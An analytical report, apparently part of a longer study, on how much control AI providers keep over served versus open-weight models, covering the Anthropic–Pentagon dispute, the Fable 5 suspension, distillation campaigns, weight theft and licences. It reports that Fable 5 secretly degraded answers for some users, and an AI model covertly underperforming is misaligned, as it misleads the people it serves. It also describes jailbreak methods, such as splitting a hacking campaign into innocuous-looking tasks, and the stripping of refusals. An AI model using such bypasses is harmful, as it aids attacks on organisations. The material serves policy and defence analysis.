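In 2026, a legal dispute over Claude produced unusually detailed public evidence about who controls a closed model after delivery. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late February and early March, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence work.

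Part of the government's case was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that it had no visibility into the deployed models and no "kill switch". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepted that account in August. Much of the account came from an Anthropic executive, but the government had offered nothing to contradict it.

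According to the order, Anthropic's role in a deployment ends once it delivers the model to the department or one of its contractors. After that, Anthropic can't read the department's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. A monitoring system gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce the two exceptions, which were only terms in a contract, much like the licence that comes with an open-weight model.

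Control over an ordinary Claude service is very different. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with the agency and the companies supplying the service to make the model usable for the agency's work.

The government's argument changed as the evidence came in. On 17 March, a senior official, Emil Michael, told the California court that Anthropic might well shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next statement, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. But in May, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) still described the Pentagon as worried that Anthropic might shut off Claude at any time.

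New versions are a more plausible source of power for Anthropic. A model on the department's network doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The department and its cloud providers test each replacement before they approve it, but Anthropic decides how to train it and whether to offer one.

Two courts weighed this differently. In August, the California court struck down one designation, partly because it saw no reason to think Anthropic would sabotage a new version. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another designation, by two votes to one, under a law with a broader definition of risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered the point about the kill switch by writing that Anthropic shapes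 Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

The dissenting judge thought that the law covered deceptive acts and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. Anthropic petitioned the appeals court again on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case. The rulings differ on what the law allows and how far to trust Anthropic, but neither depends on Anthropic having a remote off switch.

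OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department during the same dispute and, by its account, kept much more technical control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards OpenAI operates. The company can update its classifiers and use them to check for forbidden uses, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. It does not put models on "edge devices", such as a computer aboard a drone, where it would lose that control. OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

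If that description is accurate, OpenAI has more power to interfere with a running model than Anthropic ever had on these networks. But OpenAI had accepted contract language permitting all lawful purposes, and the appeals court found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing such a term. The government seems to have cared more about whether a company had the right to refuse a use than whether it had the technical means to stop it.

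A customer can judge how much control a supplier has kept by asking who can issue or refuse the keys, including the keys to the next version, and who can physically open the machine. Google holds the keys to a connected Gemini server, but the customer can reach the hardware. The government and its contractors hold everything they need to keep running the version of Claude they already have. The same questions apply to a model served from a rented data centre, where the developer's weights are also on someone else's machine.

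## When does a server's refusal fail?

A provider that keeps a model on its own server can refuse a harmful request only if it recognises the request as harmful. It also needs to know who is asking, because exemptions and bans apply to accounts. A refusal achieves little once somebody else has the same model or a good imitation of it. Providers have run into all of these problems, and some have published enough to show what went wrong and how well their response worked.

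### Recognising a harmful request

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), hackers had used the tool to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic said with high confidence that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

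The hackers chose the targets, but Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. It searched the targets' systems for valuable databases, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The hackers got around the training by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and describing it as defensive testing for a security company. Claude evaluated each task without the context that made it harmful.

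The pace of the work was harder to disguise. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. Once Anthropic noticed the activity, it spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them, warning the affected organisations and working with the authorities. The developer of a downloaded model could have done none of this. But closing the accounts couldn't recover the data the hackers had already taken.

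Anthropic responded by building better classifiers and expanding its monitoring. Its later tests suggest this helped, since an automated attacker succeeded far less often against Fable 5 than against earlier models. People have kept trying, however. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that in the eight months to September, Anthropic disrupted a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign, among other misuse. Such reports cover only the misuse a provider notices, so they can't show what share it catches.

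Some providers are much worse than others at stopping harmful requests. FAR.AI, the non-profit that took part in the Waterloo tampering study, tested four served models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity or biology. The estimate was under $300 each for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and FAR.AI found hundreds of such jailbreaks. It found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

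By comparison, Anthropic spent about $4,400 removing the refusals from GLM-5.3. Getting past the safeguards of a poorly guarded served model can therefore cost less than altering an open-weight one, although anyone who downloads an already altered copy avoids that cost. FAR.AI warns that its results don't certify any model as secure. It held back some attacks and found that a skilled attacker could discover about ten times as many jailbreaks for some models.

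FAR.AI also says every weakness it found is of a known type with existing defences. xAI and Google could therefore add those defences on their servers for all users at once. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes the general point that developers can patch a served model after a jailbreak. Anthropic patched Fable 5 in June 2026, when Amazon researchers reported a way past its cybersecurity safeguards, but a provider can patch only the jailbreaks it learns about.

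Even a good classifier will eventually miss something if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose it has a 99% chance of blocking each harmful attempt, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A server can limit this by counting blocked attempts. If the provider closes an account after ten, the attacker has just under a 10% chance of success per account and needs between ten and eleven accounts on average. How much this helps depends on how hard it is to get another account.

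### Knowing who is asking

Determined users can get accounts quite easily. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* mentions that hackers buy stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the server. Underground markets also sell jailbroken models and AI hacking services, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). To the provider, a request made with a stolen key appears to come from the key's owner, who may have years of innocent use.

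Other sellers offer access in bulk. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that resell it there anyway. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic closed one account, another took its place. The network also mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

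Large companies have also gained unauthorised access. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that several Chinese companies, including Ant Financial, had reached Claude Code through workarounds that Anthropic was preparing to block.

Resold access has also become part of ordinary cybercrime. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's explanation that attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These attackers could use a model on someone else's server instead of running one themselves.

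The NCSC added that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good security could prevent nearly all the ones it had seen. Attackers like these may not need a leading model, in which case they could use whichever source was cheapest or least likely to cut them off.

Providers have responded with stricter identity checks. Anthropic strengthened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Fraud in security research programmes is especially worrying because providers often relax safeguards for approved researchers.

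An identity check can't establish who is using an account after it has been opened. A person with a real passport and a real company can pass every check and then sell the login. A thief can take over an account whose owner passed the checks months earlier. Checking users more often would catch some of this, but it would also make more trouble for honest customers.

Providers therefore also look at how people use their accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a US advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest. This should work well against resellers, who make money by using accounts heavily. It would be less useful against a spy who sends a few dozen requests a day.

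A provider can count requests without keeping what customers write. Anthropic said in its February 2026 report on distillation that it had traced the campaigns through IP addresses, technical details attached to requests and other clues about the systems behind them. In one campaign, the accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests.

In the espionage case, however, the harm lay in how the tasks fitted together. Anthropic's investigators had so much data to examine that they used Claude to help analyse it. A provider that has promised to delete each conversation after answering has much less to examine when something goes wrong. It can still screen each request as it arrives, but the hackers had already got past that kind of check. Anthropic keeps conversations with its strongest models for 30 days, which deals with this problem but gives customers less privacy.

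Some evidence suggests that account closures have become faster. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began. Closing an account that quickly limits what its user can collect. But the number of closures is hard to interpret, because it could rise when Anthropic catches a larger share of the fraud or when there is more fraud.

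### Copying a model through its answers

A user can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without having the weights. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

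A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industry in China. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere too, and developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors, but closing an account for breaking those terms doesn't delete the answers its user has saved.

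A model distilled from another model's answers doesn't include the original provider's classifiers, which stay on the server. It may not refuse harmful requests either, since the distiller can leave refusals out of the training data. If the distiller then publishes the new model's weights, anyone can have a model with some of the original's abilities and few of its safeguards.

In the September 2026 advisory, the US agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model. If so, Moonshot did so even though Fable 5 had launched with a classifier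 meant to detect distillation.

Anthropic published its own figures the same month, attributing campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese developers. The table shows the five developers for which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives numbers. Anthropic counted over different periods, so daily averages make the comparison fairer.

| Developer | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
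|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

Traffic attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. By comparison, the three campaigns Anthropic reported in February involved just over 16 million exchanges in total.

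China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' claims "groundless and legally unsound". It had already said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports.

People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. The advisory calls it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington believes it is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

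The public evidence doesn't settle this. The number of exchanges shows how much data a company collected, but not how much that data improved its model. To measure the improvement, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data. Parts of the advisory are also imprecise about dates. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports US restrictions on selling them chips.

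Still, even if distillation is only one factor among several, people can use it to copy some of a served model's abilities from its answers. Unlike a jailbreaker, a distiller doesn't have to ask for anything harmful. A request to analyse some data looks ordinary, and the purpose becomes clear only when thousands of similar requests arrive from accounts that seem to be working together.

Anthropic has responded mainly by protecting Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. In the company's tests, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation and added a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. It also lowered usage limits for accounts that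 kept trying and began charging again for some of the requests it blocked.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these measures cut the data that distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%, though this figure wouldn't include distillers that Anthropic hasn't noticed. The classifier blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Distillers can still learn from summaries and final answers. The score of 71.8% suggests that these may be useful to them, but we can't tell how much the model gained without its score before distillation.

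Defences like these also cost the provider money, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic said it had turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and given up "meaningful" revenue. It urged other providers to build similar defences, since a distiller who can't use Claude can move to a less protected model. The US agencies recommend that companies share information, because distillers spread their requests across several providers and no single company sees the whole campaign.

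The advisory also recommends subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful to them. If the provider suspected an honest customer by mistake, that customer would get worse answers without knowing why. Developers had objected to something similar in June, when Fable 5 secretly gave worse answers to people working on leading AI models.

### Stealing the weights

If someone steals the weights, they can run the model themselves, and the original server can't block requests to that copy. They can run it without the classifiers and train away its refusals, as people do with open-weight models. Closing the thief's accounts won't disable the copy.

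Meta lost control of its first Llama model without anyone breaking into its systems. In February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. Within two weeks, anyone could download a copy online. A served model is safer because customers never receive the weights, but some employees and machines must still have access to them.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the US research institute RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways an attacker might get hold of weights, including bribing staff and exploiting software flaws. They also defined five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to withstand the most capable states. They concluded that reaching the highest level would take much more investment over the following years. They recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer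 people access to them and using chips that keep data encrypted while a model runs.

Providers can also slow a theft by limiting outgoing data, because the weights are a large file. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte. At one gigabit per second, a thief could send them out in a little over two hours. If the provider limited the outgoing connection to ten megabits per second, the same theft would take more than nine days, giving the provider much longer to notice it. Anthropic said in its May 2025 report on safeguards that it had begun to limit outgoing data from the systems that held its weights. Such a limit wouldn't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a disk.

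Anthropic's protections at that time were meant mainly to stop criminals and other groups without government backing. The company did not claim that they would stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. Outsiders also can't easily check whether such protections have worked, because copying a model leaves the original file in place, and a government that stole one might use it secretly for years.

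Keeping a model on a server lets a provider refuse requests, but not reliably, and it can recover from some of these failures better than others. It can patch a jailbreak and close a resold account, although it can't undo the harm already done. No change to its own server can disable a stolen copy, or weaken a rival's model that has already been trained on answers from the provider's model.

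## What can be done if a released model proves dangerous?

A provider that finds a problem with a served model can replace it for every user within a day or so. For example, on 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and Casper and colleagues note that outside evaluation also found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and later said that the full rollback took about 24 hours.

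OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. Some of its expert testers had felt the new version was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and none measured flattery. The rollback worked anyway because OpenAI had kept the earlier version and no user had a copy of the bad one.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fourteen months later, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at once. Anthropic had released them on 9 June 2026, after what it described as thousands of hours of safeguard testing by its own teams, the US government, Britain's AISI and private organisations. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

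Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 that week, and its researchers found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

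Anthropic says the government told it at about 1 p.m. on 12 June to take both models down within 90 minutes. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, followed at 5:21 p.m., requiring Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived, while older models such as Opus 4.8 kept running.

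The two sides gave very different accounts of how serious the flaw was. In a letter obtained by Reuters, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Administration officials believed the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports.

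Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

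Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the demonstration found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the government's first call contained no details and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

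Two weeks later, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic published a comparison in which Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tried could write it too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

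On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this bypass gave attackers little. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's reaction was far out of proportion to what the researchers had found. But Anthropic had given her the report, and outsiders can't tell whether officials had other evidence. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, and a more determined team might have got further with the same technique.

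The order may have had other reasons besides the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that, before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls and officials were unhappy about how many organisations Anthropic had let use Mythos. That would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic deliberately offered that model with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards revealed little new about the dangers of Mythos 5.

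Mythos 5 was also the first to return. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore it to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It was the less protected model, but Anthropic knew exactly who would be using it.

Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5, and it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company said that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Within days, users were complaining that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted more of their programming, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

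Anthropic could have trained and installed the same classifier while Fable 5 was still running. The suspension therefore prevented harm only if people could have used the bypass to do something dangerous in the meantime, and the comparison with weaker models suggests they couldn't have done much. The suspension did show that a provider can withdraw a model in one evening from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's estimate.

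### Who gets to use the off switch

The government's authority to order the shutdown was doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Other experts pointed out that Anthropic gives people remote access to its models rather than exporting them, and that the export regulations don't cover remote access. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied at once, so no court decided the question.

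Other parts of the government did not have to agree either. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. In August, a group of senators complained in a letter about the process and its lack of transparency (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

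CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a law that sets out how, with a transparent process and decisions based on technical facts.

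Part of the problem was the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what the user could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use in a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's comparison is right. It might score high on ease of use, since it apparently took little more than a request to fix some code. Even with the scale, the government and the company would have to argue over which score should matter most, but they would be judging the technique by the same criteria.

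### Why nobody can recall published weights

If Amazon's researchers had found a serious flaw in an open-weight model, its developer could not have done what Anthropic did. Each download is a complete working copy that runs without contacting the developer. Z.ai could delete GLM-5.3 from its own page and publish a safer version, but the files people already have would stay the same. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update with its release of gpt-oss, which it could not reverse.

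Copies also spread quickly. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026. By 2 September, people had downloaded the full model 94,403 times and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, 441,348 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Others had already produced compressed versions that need less memory, and one set had 74,544 downloads.

These figures count downloads, and one company may download a model many times. But a few copies would be enough to keep a model available. Suppose 50,000 people had a dangerous model. Even if 99% of them deleted it when the developer asked, 500 would still have a copy, and any of them could put it back online.

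A corrected version of an open-weight model is still worth publishing, because many accidental faults hurt the person running the model. A clinic whose model flattered patients the way GPT-4o did would want the replacement, and so would a business whose model followed instructions hidden in emails. But the developer can't take an ability away from people who want to misuse it, because someone who wants the model to write ransomware has no reason to install a version that is more likely to refuse.

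### Removing files from hosting sites

Most people get open weights from a few large websites, which can delete the files. The biggest is Hugging Face, whose content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

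In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still had another version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed on Hugging Face, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The creator claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Someone else's version was described as built for offensive cybersecurity. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

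The policy is hard to apply because it depends on what a model is designed for. Someone who removes a model's refusals may want to attack a hospital, or may be a novelist or security tester who is tired of being refused, and the resulting files can be almost identical. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that doing so just "turns a model into an answering machine". In practice, a site can easily spot a model advertised for crime, unless its creator changes the advertisement, which is easy to do.

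Removal still has some value. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the stripped model to everyone. When a site deletes a file, people no longer come across it there by searching, and those looking for it have to find a less convenient source. A local check gives roughly the same protection, since it stops people who don't try very hard.

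### Refusing to run the model

A very large model is hard to use even for someone who has the file. The full GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights. Featherless' *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists it in a format that uses one byte per weight, so the weights take up about 753 gigabytes. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 24 cards just to hold the model.

Many people pay a hosting company to run a released model for them. If the model turned out to be dangerous, the host could stop offering it, and customers with no other way to run it would lose access immediately.

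A customer refused by one host could probably find another. Featherless sells access to GLM-5.3, and IntuitionLabs notes that Cloudflare does too. Featherless charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, the same prices that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives for Z.ai's own service, so customers could switch between Featherless and Z.ai without paying more. Cutting off a model completely would require every host in every country to refuse to run it, including hosts that compete for the customers others reject.

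Hardware is also becoming less of an obstacle. The full GLM-5.3 would need about 377 gigabytes of memory if compressed to half a byte per weight, and GLM-5.3-Flash would need about 160. Some expensive desktop computers have that much. The models lose some quality and run slowly on such machines, but nobody can cut off the owner's access by closing an account.

### What a licence can do

Developers disagree about how many conditions to put in a licence. GLM-5.3-Flash, which has about 320 billion weights, is released under the permissive MIT licence. The full GLM-5.3 model has its own licence, which follows the MIT text closely but adds a condition. Some accounts mistakenly describe the full model as MIT-licensed.

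A company that sells access to models as a service must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $10 billion in any 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the condition in full. According to noze, products that merely have the model built into a feature are exempt.

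This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies. It could, for example, ask them to screen customers' requests. It could also use the review to protect its own hosting business, and the quoted text doesn't commit it to either. Smaller hosts aren't affected. The review is the only condition Z.ai added, so the licence doesn't forbid using GLM-5.3 to break into computers, though that is already illegal in most places.

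Other Chinese developers have gone further. Brand and Lambert report that hosting companies need a commercial agreement to offer Moonshot's Kimi K3, and that the licence for MiniMax M3 prohibits certain uses. Google and Meta, by contrast, have moved to Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence.

Licences work best against companies that can be identified and sued and have money to lose. A large cloud provider will probably obey the terms. A ransomware gang is already risking prison, so a claim for breach of licence is unlikely to deter it. Even if a developer found out who had misused its model and won in court, it could not disable the copy.

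### Deciding before release

These measures make a dangerous open-weight model less convenient to obtain or use, but none of them recalls the copies people have already downloaded. If a fault takes two months of public use to notice, a served model exposes people to it for about two months, while an open-weight model can expose them for as long as anyone still uses the old copy. A developer of open weights therefore has to make its most important safety decision before it publishes them.

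One option is to release the model in stages. In 2019, OpenAI published GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest. At each stage it could look for misuse and decide whether to continue. Casper and colleagues suggest giving people partial access first, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans. Partial access is reversible because the model is still on the developer's servers.

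Z.ai followed this pattern with GLM-5.3, though quickly. During the planned two-week delay, it offered the model through its own service but limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably make attacks much worse. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, 11 days after announcing the model.

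Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after its release. Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai defended the release by arguing that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have strong defensive tools too, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't decide who gets them. Z.ai also promised to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to the model.

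The 11-day delay gave defenders a head start on repairing the flaws Z.ai's models had already found, over 1,000 of which Z.ai rated critical or high in severity. But 11 days is very little time to repair that many, especially for projects that depend on volunteers. Z.ai also used the delay to strengthen the model's safeguards. Anthropic's researchers got past these a month later, both by prompting and by changing the weights, so the stronger safeguards did little to stop capable attackers.

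A delay does the most good if the developer learns something that makes it cancel the release. The tests have to resemble what people will do with the model after its release. Partners who use the model on Z.ai's servers don't see what it does once someone has removed its refusals, so a developer has to make that altered version itself, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. The developer also has to be willing to cancel. Z.ai announced its release date before the tests were complete, then released the model three days before that date.

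Cancelling the release of GLM-5.3 would not have withheld everything either, because in June Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2, which uses the same base model. The company attributes all the improvement between the two to further training. On ExploitBench, the score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. A rival with enough money and skill could attempt similar training on the older weights. Repeating the training would be far harder than downloading GLM-5.3, so cancelling the release would still have delayed rivals.

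### What the law requires

In 2024, the US government considered restricting open weights and decided to wait. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published that July by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks, compare them with those of closed models and other existing tools, and be ready to act if the risks grew. No open-weight model at the time had capabilities close to those of GLM-5.3.

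The European Union had already adopted its AI Act by then, and California and New York have since passed their own laws. All three laws cover the most powerful models. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties under the other two already apply.

| Law | Whom it covers | Before release | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | Document the model and, if it poses systemic risk, test it and reduce the risks | Report it without undue delay if the model poses systemic risk |
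| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties falling on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Report it within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework | Report it within 72 hours |

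The EU law is the only one of the three that treats open-weight models significantly differently. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence can skip some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. The full GLM-5.3 might not qualify for the exemption in any case, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict use based on the user's size.

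The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. For a served model, that would work much as the American order did in June. With open weights, the developer could stop offering the file in Europe and ask hosting sites to remove it, but could not delete copies that people had already downloaded. The law nonetheless uses the word "recall" for both kinds of model.

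People who alter a model mostly fall outside these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Anthropic's researchers used far less than that to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. The threshold exempts thousands of small companies that customise models for ordinary reasons, but a change that needs little computing can make a model much more dangerous without making anyone new responsible under these rules. Other laws, such as those against hacking, still apply.

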